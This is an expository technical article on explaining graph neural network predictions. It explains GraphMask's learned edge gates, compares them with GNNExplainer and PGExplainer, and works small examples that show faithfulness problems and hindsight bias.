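# Edge masking and relevant-walk explanations of graph neural networks, and how they are validated

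## What does a graph neural network compute, and what counts as explaining its prediction?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, a citation network is a graph of papers and references, and a parse tree links each word of a sentence to the words that depend on it. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and predicts something about it, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or what subject a paper belongs to. It holds a vector for each node, and each layer updates every node's vector using messages from the node's neighbours.

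GNNs, like other neural networks, return a prediction without a reason for it. Since 2019, researchers have published many methods for tracing a prediction back to the input graph. Two of them, GraphMask and GNN-LRP, date from 2020. GraphMask learns which messages a trained network does not need, and GNN-LRP divides the output among the paths that information takes through the layers. Judging either method requires some understanding of what the network computes.

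### Message passing

Every node $v$ starts with a vector $h_v^{(0)}$, for instance a code for the type of atom. Layer $k$ then computes a message for each edge and combines the messages that arrive at each node. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, the paper that introduced GraphMask, define the two steps with one function each:

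$$m_{u \to v}^{(k)} = M^{(k)}\big(r_{uv},\; h_u^{(k-1)},\; h_v^{(k-1)}\big)$$

$$h_v^{(k)} = A^{(k)}\big(\{m_{u \to v}^{(k)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the message function, $A$ is the aggregation function, $r_{uv}$ is the type of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. After the last layer, a readout turns the node vectors into a prediction. It needs only one node's vector to classify that node, but usually sums or averages all the node vectors before classifying a whole graph. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) gave the scheme its general form in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, after observing that at least eight existing models fitted it.

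Each layer carries information one step along the graph, so the prediction an $L$-layer network makes for a node can depend on nodes up to $L$ steps away. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) calls this region the node's computation graph. Nothing outside it can affect the prediction for that node, so the search for an explanation can be limited to this region.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, the paper behind GNN-LRP, write the same computation with matrices. They stack the node vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$ and split each layer $t$ into two steps:

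$$\text{aggregate: } Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1} \qquad\qquad \text{combine: } H_t = \mathcal{C}_t(Z_t)$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ represents the graph. It has one row and one column per node, and a non-zero entry wherever an edge exists. It usually also has non-zero entries on the diagonal, called self-connections, which let a node's old vector contribute to its new one. The combine function $\mathcal{C}_t$ is a small neural network that acts on each row separately.

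### A path of three nodes

A small example has three nodes in a line, A–B–C, each with a self-connection. Each node holds a single number instead of a vector. A starts at 1, B at 0 and C at 2. The network has two layers, all weights are 1, and the combine step changes nothing. In each layer, every node therefore adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, and the readout sums the nodes' final numbers.

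In the first layer A becomes 1 + 0 = 1, B becomes 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and C becomes 0 + 2 = 2. In the second layer A becomes 1 + 3 = 4, B becomes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, and C becomes 3 + 2 = 5. The output is 15.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | **15** |

Although B contributed nothing of its own, it ends with the largest number because everything that passes between A and C goes through it. An explanation that scored only the input values would miss B's role.

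### How the common types of network differ

The example uses a plain sum. So does the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, designed to tell apart as many graphs as message passing allows:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary small neural network, and $\epsilon$ sets the extra weight on the node's own vector. With $\epsilon = 0$ and no MLP, this is the path example. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it preserves how many neighbours of each kind a node has, whereas a mean preserves only the proportions and a maximum only which kinds are present. The sum is also convenient for explanation because deleting an edge removes one term from a node's total and leaves the other terms in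 that layer unchanged.

That is not true of the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. A GCN divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, here including the self-connection. In the path, B has degree 3 and C has degree 2, so the first message from C to B is 2/√6, or about 0.82. Now delete the edge between A and B. B's degree falls to 2, and the message from C to B rises to 2/√4 = 1. Deleting one edge has strengthened another. (Xu and colleagues describe the GCN as taking a mean over the neighbourhood, which is a simplification of this rule but has the same side effect.)

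Relational GCNs handle graphs with several types of edge, such as a knowledge base in which one edge means "educated at" and another "lives in". *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version with a separate weight matrix for each type and direction of edge, and another for the self-connection. This network also divides the messages of each type by a constant, often the number of neighbours of that type. The division is optional, and the small relational network in GraphMask's first test sums the messages without dividing them.

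Graph attention networks (Veličković et al., *Graph Attention Networks*, 2017) replace the fixed divisor with learned weights. The network computes a score for each neighbour from the two nodes' vectors, then applies a softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. Each weight therefore depends on which other neighbours are present. Suppose B in the path gives A, itself and C a weight of one third each. Its new value is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. If the edge to A is removed and the other two weights grow to one half, B's value is still (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so by this test A made no difference. If A's message is instead set to zero while the weights stay at one third, B's value drops to 2/3.

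An edge can be removed in two ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether it mattered. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edge set. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and leaves degrees, normalisation and attention unchanged. Both give the same result when messages are combined by plain sums, which is one reason the path example is easy to reason about while real networks often are not.

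### Why the graph is an unusual input

An image enters an image classifier once, at the bottom. A graph enters a GNN at every layer, because $\Lambda$ decides who sends messages to whom each time. Schnake and colleagues make this visible by writing the whole network as one nested function, with $g$ as the readout:

$$f(\Lambda; H_0) = g\big(H_T(\Lambda, H_{T-1}(\Lambda, \ldots H_1(\Lambda, H_0)))\big)$$

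In the path example, this amounts to multiplying the input by $\Lambda$ twice. Every term in the output contains a product of two entries of $\Lambda$, one from each layer, which makes it difficult to assign an edge a single importance score.

Removing the edge between A and B from the first layer only reduces the output from 15 to 12. Removing it from the second layer only reduces the output to 11, and removing it from both reduces the output to 9. The separate losses of 3 and 4 add up to 7, but the joint loss is 6 because both separate losses count A's starting value of 1. That value travels to B in the first layer and back to A in the second, so removing the edge from either layer is enough to lose it.

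An edge's effect also depends on which other edges are present. With both edges of the path removed, only the self-connections remain and the output is 3. Adding A–B alone raises it to 6, a gain of 3, and adding B–C alone raises it to 9, a gain of 6. Adding both raises it to 15, a gain of 12, which is 3 more than the separate gains combined. The extra 3 comes from the values that cross the whole path, A's 1 to C and C's 2 to A. Because this requires both edges, any rule for dividing the 3 between them is a convention.

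Ying and colleagues point to tasks where an edge matters to a trained network only if another route closes a cycle with it, so no sum of separate edge scores can describe the effect. They also used attention weights as a baseline explanation. A node's direct neighbour can also be its neighbour at two steps, so it was not obvious which layer's weights to report, and they averaged the weights over the layers.

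An explanation of a GNN's prediction therefore has to specify the layer in which an edge mattered, and often the other edges it acted with. GraphMask specifies the layer by making a separate decision for every edge in every layer. GNN-LRP scores whole walks, which are sequences of nodes with one step per layer, so each score identifies both the layer in which each edge is used and the other edges used with it.

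### What an explanation has to get right

All the methods covered here work after training, with the network's weights fixed. For a single prediction, each method produces an attribution, which assigns importance scores to parts of the input or of the computation. These parts may be nodes, edges, messages or walks.

People want attributions to be both plausible and faithful, and the two are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For example, a system may have an extra component, trained on reasons that humans wrote, that generates reasons for the model's decisions. These reasons will sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made its decisions. Jacovi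 and Goldberg argue that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer, applied to a network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. This is good evidence that the explanation is plausible but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because a network can predict mutagenicity from some other feature that tends to occur in the same molecules. A correct explanation of such a network would look wrong to a chemist. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, assess plausibility and faithfulness separately when they compare ten explanation methods. They judge plausibility by whether an explanation matches the pattern that an accurate network should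 have learned, and faithfulness with fidelity scores, which measure how the network's output responds to the explanation.

Faithfulness needs a further distinction before anyone can test it. A part of the graph is sufficient for a prediction if the network still makes the prediction when it has only that part. A part is necessary if the network no longer makes the prediction without it. (Longa and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for the score that measures the effect of removal.)

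The path example shows that an edge can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If the readout predicts "yes" for any sum above 5, the full graph's sum of 15 gives a "yes". A–B alone gives 6 and B–C alone gives 9, so either edge is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because the other is enough if one is removed. If the threshold is 10 instead, both edges are necessary and neither is sufficient, even though the node values, messages and sum of 15 are unchanged. A claim that a subgraph "explains" a prediction is thus hard to assess without knowing which of the two properties the method searched for.

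### Two earlier approaches

Erasure search looks for the largest set of features that can be removed without changing the prediction, and the features that remain are the explanation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who built GraphMask as a tractable substitute, value erasure search because it guarantees that the network reaches the same prediction without any information from the removed features. Methods that rank features by gradients or attention weights do not guarantee this for the features they rank low.

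The number of subsets to try doubles with each added message. The path example has four messages per layer, one in each direction along each edge, so its two layers give eight messages and 2⁸ = 256 subsets. A language-processing network can have three layers and thousands of edges per example, which makes an exhaustive search infeasible. Removing one feature at a time is faster, but still too slow at that scale according to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, and it underestimates the importance of features that can substitute for each other. With the cutoff at 5, deleting either edge of the path alone leaves the prediction at yes, so a one-at-a-time test would score both edges at zero, although deleting both lowers the sum to 3 and changes the prediction to no.

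GNNExplainer avoids the search by making it continuous. Its formal goal is the small subgraph $G_S$ that shares the most information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

In this formula $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $X_S$ for the features of the nodes in the subgraph. The network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task reduces to finding the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain. Since the number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of edges, Ying and colleagues attach a number between 0 and 1 to each edge instead of choosing edges outright. They multiply the adjacency matrix $A_c$ of the computation graph, entry by entry, by a mask $\sigma(M)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each entry of $M$ into that range. To explain why the network predicted class $y$, they then minimise

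$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\; X = X_c\big)$$

by gradient descent on $M$, with the weights of the network $\Phi$ frozen. One penalty on the sum of the mask keeps the explanation small, and another, on the entropy of each entry, pushes the values towards 0 or 1. At the end a threshold discards the low values. A similar mask can select node features. The whole optimisation starts afresh for every prediction.

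Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation replaces a random subgraph with an averaged, fractional one, which is justified only if the objective is convex. A neural network's objective is not convex, so they rely on the observation that the result is usually good in practice. On synthetic graphs with planted patterns, GNNExplainer outperformed gradient and attention baselines by 17.1% on average. In those tests they limited the explanation to the size of the planted pattern, which a user with a real graph would not know.

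The objective also rewards something narrower than "importance". *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) classes it as a criterion of sufficiency, because it favours subgraphs that support the prediction by themselves and does not check what happens without them. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) derives the exact optimum for a simple case, a yes-or-no prediction that depends on a sum over a node's neighbours. The optimum keeps exactly the edges whose contribution to the sum, the gradient times the input, is positive. It drops edges that counted against the prediction, although the network used them too and a faithful account of how it reached its output would have to include them.

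A soft mask has one entry per edge for the whole network, so it cannot distinguish an edge that matters in the first layer from one that matters in the second. Fractional values can also create signals that the original graph did not contain, which *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) calls introduced evidence. A small value also weakens an edge's messages without removing them. If the edge A–B in the path has a gate of 0.1 in both layers, the output is 9.51, whereas deleting the edge gives 9. The difference is small here, but the gated messages still carry A's value, and later layers of a trained network could amplify it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object to GNNExplainer because a low score in a soft mask does not guarantee that the network can do without the edge.

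## How does edge masking decide which messages a model can do without?

GraphMask replaces the search over subsets of messages with a small neural network, the gate network, which predicts for each message separately whether the GNN can do without it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train one gate network per task on many examples, then apply it to graphs outside the training data. They call this amortisation because the work of training the network is spread over all the examples.

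### From the original run to the masked run

To explain one prediction, GraphMask goes through four steps:

1. Run the frozen GNN on the graph and record every node vector and every message.
2. For each edge in each layer, compute a gate from the vectors of the two nodes and the message between them.
3. Where the gate is closed, replace the message with a baseline message, a learned vector that all edges in that layer share.
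4. Run the GNN again with these replacements.

If the prediction is the same after the second run, Schlichtkrull and colleagues count the replaced messages as superfluous. In symbols, the gate and the new message are

$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, m_{u \to v}^{(k)}\big)$$

$$\tilde m_{u \to v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u \to v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

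A gate of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it with the baseline $b^{(k)}$. GraphMask learns only the weights $\pi$ of the gate network and one baseline per layer.

Replacing a message in one layer changes what later layers compute. Suppose that in the path A–B–C, GraphMask replaces the first-layer message from A to B with a baseline of 0.5. B receives 0.5 instead of 1 and finishes the layer at 2.5 instead of 3. In the second layer, B sends 2.5 to each neighbour, and the output falls from 15 to 13.5. The gates do not change during this second run, because GraphMask computed all of them from the original run.

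The gate network joins the three input vectors end to end and passes them through a linear layer, layer normalisation (which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread), a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) and a second linear layer. It outputs a single number, the gate's location. A high location means that the gate is probably open. Each GNN layer has its own gate network weights.

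Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the gate network only the information that the GNN had when it computed the message, so the gate network cannot use later layers or the final prediction. This restriction and the training on many examples are both meant to prevent hindsight bias, the error of keeping a subgraph that happens to reproduce the output even though the model used more of the graph.

### Why a closed message does not become zero

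Closing a gate by setting the message to zero can change a GNN's output even when the message carries no information about the answer, because the network can depend on how many messages a node receives. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a network trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable on nodes with few. For example, a node might sum 20 messages, 18 equal to 1 and two equal to 3, for a total of 24. If only the two large messages carry information about the answer, an explanation should drop the other 18. But setting those to zero reduces the total to 6, and the later layers may never have received such a small total in training. The output changes, so the 18 messages look necessary. Replacing each of the 18 with a baseline of 1 keeps the total at 24.

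The baseline thus lets GraphMask discard messages that affect the prediction only through their number. A GCN divides messages by node degrees, and a closed edge counts toward those degrees, so closing one edge does not strengthen the messages on others. Closing an edge differs from deleting it, however, because a closed edge still sends a constant to its target.

*RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for networks that predict missing links in knowledge graphs, handles the degree problem differently. It scales each message by a soft mask and adjusts the aggregation to match. If the network averages its messages, the method divides by the effective number of neighbours that the mask leaves. This correction can't be applied to a network that sums its messages, because a sum has no divisor.

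A learned baseline can make a message seem superfluous merely by copying it. In the path, the first-layer message from A to B is 1. If GraphMask fitted the baseline to this graph alone, the baseline could also be 1, and closing the gate would change nothing. On a second graph where A starts at 4, replacing the message with the same baseline would lower the output from 30 to 21. A baseline fitted to many graphs cannot copy the particular message in each.

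An experiment on an earlier method supports this reasoning. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced DiffMask, which masks the inputs or hidden states of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) in much the same way. They object to replacing masked values with zeros because a zero vector is not guaranteed to be free of information. When they optimised the masks and the baseline for a single sentence in a sentiment classifier, DiffMask masked every hidden state in every layer, since the baseline had adapted to that sentence. When they also removed the learned baseline, no meaningful pattern emerged. The baseline is useful only together with training on many examples.

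### The objective

GraphMask should close as many gates as possible while the output stays close to the original. It cannot demand an identical output, because even a harmless replacement shifts the numbers slightly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore choose a divergence $D_\star$, which measures how far apart two outputs are, and a tolerance $\beta$. The problem is then

$$\min_{\pi,\, b} \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_\star\big[f(\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{X}) \,\|\, f(\mathcal{G}_S, \mathcal{X})\big] \le \beta$$

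for the examples in the training set. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when a gate is not exactly zero, so the double sum counts the open gates. $\mathcal{X}$ stands for the input vectors and $\mathcal{G}_S$ for the graph with its gates applied.

Gradient descent does not handle hard constraints directly. Lagrangian relaxation turns the constraint into a price $\lambda$ on divergence and lets training find the right price:

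$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi,\, b} \sum_{(\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{X})} \Big( \text{number of open gates} + \lambda\,\big(D_\star - \beta\big) \Big)$$

While the divergence exceeds the tolerance, $\lambda$ rises and the objective puts more weight on accuracy. Once the divergence is below the tolerance, $\lambda$ falls and closing gates gets more relative weight. Suppose the tolerance is 0.03, and one mask keeps 10 messages with a divergence of 0.01 while a second keeps 4 with a divergence of 0.05. The objective to be minimized is 10 − 0.02λ for the first mask and 4 + 0.02λ for the second. The second mask has the lower value until λ reaches 150, but it violates the tolerance, so λ keeps rising until the first mask's value is lower.

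This improves on a fixed penalty because the user sets a limit on the change in output instead of guessing how many units of accuracy one message is worth. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a tolerance of 0.03 worked well on all their tasks. If the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, this tolerance allows the probability a two-class network gives one class to fall from 0.90 to about 0.81 after masking.

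However, the tolerance doesn't guarantee that each prediction stays the same. A probability of 0.51 can fall to about 0.39 within the tolerance, which changes the predicted class. The same penalty weight also applies to the whole training set, so small divergences on some graphs can offset a large one on another, and graphs outside the training set are not constrained. For any given explanation, only the second run shows whether the prediction stayed the same.

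*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies nearly the same method to the connections inside transformers. It freezes the model and learns a mask for each connection that interpolates between the normal activation and one from a corrupted input. The corrupted activation serves the same purpose as GraphMask's baseline. The Lagrangian term enforces a target sparsity (the share of connections to remove), whereas GraphMask fixes how much the output may change, and that limit determines how many messages remain.

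### Why counting gates gives no gradient

Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, but small changes usually leave the number of open gates the same. A gate that moves from 0.7 to 0.6 still counts as open, and the count drops only when the gate reaches exactly zero. The derivative of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. A gate network that outputs only 0 or 1 adds a second obstacle, because the step function that produces those outputs has the same kind of derivative.

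Making the gates random removes both obstacles. The gate network then controls the probability that a gate is open, which can change smoothly even though each sampled gate is open or closed. REINFORCE trains such gates by sampling them and making the samples that did well more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy, though correct on average. Straight-through estimators use the step function in the forward pass and ignore it when computing the gradient, which introduces a bias. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose the Hard Concrete distribution, which avoids that bias and has less noise than REINFORCE.

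De Cao and colleagues compared Hard Concrete masks with REINFORCE on a sentiment classifier small enough for an exact erasure search. They optimised a separate mask for each sentence and measured how well the masks agreed with the true optimum. Hard Concrete found the optimum for 33% of sentences and REINFORCE for 9%. Their F1 scores for agreement on individual words, which combine precision and recall, were 81 and 74 out of 100. Because Hard Concrete still missed the optimum for two thirds of the sentences, a mask learned this way may not be the smallest one that satisfies the constraint.

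### The Hard Concrete distribution

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, designed the distribution to remove weights from a network during training. It produces a gate in three steps. With $\gamma$ for the location, $\tau$ for a parameter called the temperature, and $l$ and $r$ for the stretch limits ($l$ is below 0 and $r$ above 1), they are

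$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar s = s\,(r - l) + l, \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0, \bar s)\big)$$

The first step draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a number $s$, also strictly between 0 and 1. A low temperature pushes $s$ towards 0 or 1. The second step stretches the interval to run from $l$ to $r$, which turns $s$ into $\bar s$. The third step sets values of $\bar s$ below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

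This example uses the limits of −0.1 and 1.1 from Louizos and colleagues and the temperature of 1/3 from Schlichtkrull and colleagues. At a location of −3, a draw of $u$ = 0.5 gives $s$ ≈ 0.0001, which is stretched to about −0.1 and then clipped to a gate of 0. A rarer draw of $u$ = 0.95 gives $s$ ≈ 0.46 and a gate of about 0.45.

The gate is zero whenever $s$ is at most $-l/(r-l)$, here 1/12. Working back to $u$ gives the probability that a gate is not zero:

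$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\gamma - \tau \log\frac{-l}{r}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\gamma + \tfrac{1}{3}\log 11\right) \approx \sigma(\gamma + 0.80)$$

This is about 0.94 at location 2 and about 0.10 at location −3. A similar calculation gives the probability that the gate is exactly 1.

| Location | Gate is 0 | Gate between 0 and 1 | Gate is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
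| −3 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

GraphMask replaces the count of open gates by the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected count. The sum has a useful gradient everywhere. At location 0, for instance, lowering the location by 0.1 lowers the expected count by about 0.02. The gradient of the divergence is computed through the sampled gates instead. The randomness comes from $u$, which does not depend on any weight, so the gate is an ordinary function of the location and the chain rule applies. A gate passes a gradient only when its sample falls between 0 and 1, since a clipped gate does not move when the location changes slightly. The middle column of the table shows how often samples fall in that range. Louizos and colleagues accept the missing gradients in order to get exact zeros, and note that networks with ReLUs train well despite the same property.

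GraphMask's gates are designed to reach exactly zero because any other value, like those in GNNExplainer's soft masks, lets part of the message through. After training, GraphMask therefore scores each message by the probability that its gate is non-zero rather than by its average gate value. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiments, these probabilities ended close to 0 or 1, so few messages were borderline.

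The appendix to the GraphMask paper prints the stretch limits in the wrong order, as $s\,(l - r) + r$, and the DiffMask appendix has the same formula. With limits of −0.1 and 1.1, implementing it as printed reverses the gate, so that location 2 gives a non-zero gate only 23% of the time. The formula also contradicts the surrounding text, in which a negative location favours 0. The correct formula is $s\,(r - l) + l$, as given by Louizos and colleagues and in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

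The GraphMask paper gives no values for the limits, but the choice makes little difference. Limits of −0.2 and 1.2 change the two probabilities from 0.94 to 0.93 and from 0.10 to 0.08. DiffMask sets the upper limit to 1.0, so a gate is never exactly 1. De Cao and colleagues did this because they care only whether a gate is zero.

### Training choices and cost

Several settings affect whether the training works:

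- **Open gates at the start.** Schlichtkrull and colleagues add 2 to every location, so that an untrained gate network begins with nearly all gates open. They describe this as essential. A gate network that began by closing messages at random would damage the output before it had learned which messages to spare.
- **Layers from the top down.** Training starts with gates on the last GNN layer only, adds the layer below after a set number of iterations, and continues down to the first. The best interval was one iteration for a model that labels the roles of words in a sentence and three for a question-answering model.
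- **Separate learning rates.** The price λ has its own optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01 against 0.0001 for the gate network, so it can react quickly when the divergence goes over the tolerance.

Each training iteration runs the original GNN forward once to compute the gates, then runs the masked GNN forward and backward. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say this takes at most twice as long as an equivalent iteration on the GNN alone, and they ran all their experiments on one graphics card. After training, explaining a new graph takes only the two forward runs.

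Some GNNs do not compute messages one edge at a time. They multiply a matrix of all node vectors by the adjacency matrix, which is faster but never produces the separate messages that the gate network needs. Building an input for every possible pair of nodes would take time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, with a neural network to run on each pair. For these models GraphMask has a cheaper form that computes the locations for all pairs through a matrix product:

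$$\hat\gamma^{(k)} = \hat W_r^{(k)}\, \text{ReLU}\big(\text{LN}(\hat W_1^{(k)} H^{(k)})\big)\, H^{(k)\top}$$

LN is layer normalisation, $H$ holds the node vectors, and each edge type $r$ has its own matrix $\hat W_r$. This bilinear form scores a pair of nodes by transforming one node's vector and comparing it with the other's. It no longer uses the message itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used this form for the question-answering model and used the full gate network for the role-labelling model.

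Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov released code for their own experiments, but many people will encounter GraphMask through PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for graph networks. Its implementation, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, departs from the published method in ways that affect the result. It trains on the single graph it has to explain, so it loses amortisation, which protects against a baseline that copies the messages. It resets the penalty weight λ to its starting value at every step, so the penalty can never build up. At the end it averages the gates over the layers, so the user can't tell in which layer an edge mattered.

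Two further details in that code look like errors. It applies layer normalisation and a ReLU to every message before gating, so even with all gates open the network differs from the trained one. It also rounds a gate to 1 only if it exceeds the midpoint between the smallest and largest gates in its layer, so if all of them equal 1, the code closes them all. Results from this implementation are therefore weak evidence about GraphMask as published.

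### PGExplainer, a concurrent method

In the same year, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, presented PGExplainer, which also trains one network to mask edges across many examples. They started from GNNExplainer's objective but treat the subgraph $G_S$ as a random graph in which each edge is present or absent independently of the others. They then replace each yes-or-no choice with a weight

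$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is the first step of the Hard Concrete distribution without the stretching and clipping. PGExplainer samples several weighted graphs, runs the frozen GNN on each and minimises the cross-entropy between the original prediction and the new ones. Cross-entropy is low when the new predictions give high probability to the classes that the original favoured. PGExplainer also keeps GNNExplainer's penalties on size and entropy, with strengths of 0.05 and 1.0.

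Without clipping, a PGExplainer weight is never exactly zero. Luo and colleagues also keep the weights soft by lowering the temperature only from 5 to 2, because lower temperatures can hinder training. At a temperature of 2, an edge with $\omega$ = −3 has a typical weight of 0.18, so nearly a fifth of its signal still gets through. A GraphMask gate with the same location parameter is exactly zero in nine samples out of ten. PGExplainer therefore ranks the edges by weight and presents the top ones as the explanation.

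A small neural network computes $\omega_{ij}$ from the final-layer vectors of the edge's two nodes. For node classification, it also receives the final-layer vector of the node being classified. PGExplainer therefore scores an edge using what the GNN computed after all its layers, including the vector from which the GNN made its prediction. GraphMask's design prevents this. PGExplainer trains on many examples, which limits how far it can tailor a mask to one answer, but it lacks GraphMask's second safeguard.

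| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | One prediction | Many predictions | Many predictions |
| Scores | One per edge | One per edge | One per edge and layer |
| Basis for a score | Fitted directly | Final-layer node vectors | Node vectors and message in that layer |
| Exact zeros in training | No | No | Yes |
| A rejected edge carries | A weakened message | A weakened message | The baseline message |
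| What sets the size | Penalties and a threshold | Penalties and a chosen number of edges | Tolerance on the output |

Luo and colleagues wanted PGExplainer to be fast as well as to give a shared view of the model. It needs only one pass over the edges to explain a new graph, whereas GNNExplainer repeats its whole optimisation. They measured PGExplainer as up to 108 times faster, not counting the time to train it. GraphMask is also fast on new graphs because it doesn't repeat its optimisation for each one.

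A ranking does not show whether the GNN would behave the same way on the selected edges alone, because during training the GNN made its masked predictions with every edge partly present. *RACE* (2026), a method for graphs with several types of node and edge, includes this check in its algorithm. It learns soft masks to find the edges whose removal would change a prediction, but does not use the masks as the explanation. Instead, it deletes edges in batches in order of their scores, runs the GNN on each reduced graph, and then restores every deleted edge that was not needed to change the prediction.

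## Why can the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction be the wrong explanation?

Hindsight bias, the error that GraphMask tries to prevent, affects methods that reward small subgraphs and fit each one to a single prediction. These methods start from the prediction and search for the smallest subgraph that reproduces it, which can be much smaller than the part of the graph the network used. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a synthetic task to test for this bias.

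### A star with coloured edges

Each graph in the task is a star, with one central node joined to 6 to 12 outer nodes by coloured edges. A query names two colours, x and y, and the network predicts whether the graph has more x edges than y edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a one-layer relational GCN that classifies every example correctly.

If the task is to predict whether a star has more x edges than y edges, the answer for a star with three x edges, two y edges and three edges of other colours is yes. Erasure search keeps only one x edge, because one x edge and no y edges still give the answer yes. The ground truth that Schlichtkrull and colleagues state contains all five x and y edges, since the network has to count both colours to compare them. The single edge therefore has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2. If the star has two x edges and three y edges instead, the answer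 is no, and the search removes every edge because having no edges also gives the answer no, so recall is zero.

The choice of edge is also arbitrary. Of the 256 subsets of the eight edges, 128 preserve the yes, and the smallest are the three that contain only one x edge. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same problem in text. In one of its examples, the word "amazing" occurs twice and either occurrence is enough for the prediction, but the second occurrence does not reflect how the model decided.

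In this star, removing the chosen edge changes the prediction to no, because two x edges then tie with two y edges and a tie means no. The edge is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, so removing it does not expose the error. The weakness appears only when the other edges vary. If we keep the chosen x edge and flip a coin to decide whether to keep each of the other seven, the answer changes to no with probability 5/16.

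*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) calls the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction a "trivial explanation". It compares this with a prime implicant, a subgraph that preserves the prediction no matter which of the remaining edges are added back, and that contains no smaller subgraph with this property. In the example, the prime implicant is the three x edges. Two x edges would not be enough, because adding both y edges would produce a tie.

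The example has three candidate explanations, with one, three and five edges. The prime implicant omits the y edges because removing one cannot turn a yes into a no. But the network still had to check that there were only two y edges. They belong in the explanation if it should describe the computation, but not if it should only list the support for the answer.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree. For example, one classifier checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. When both output yes, any single edge is a trivial explanation for either. Similarly, in the star task, a network that only checked for an x edge would also get a single x edge as its explanation, so a user could not tell whether the network compares the two colours.

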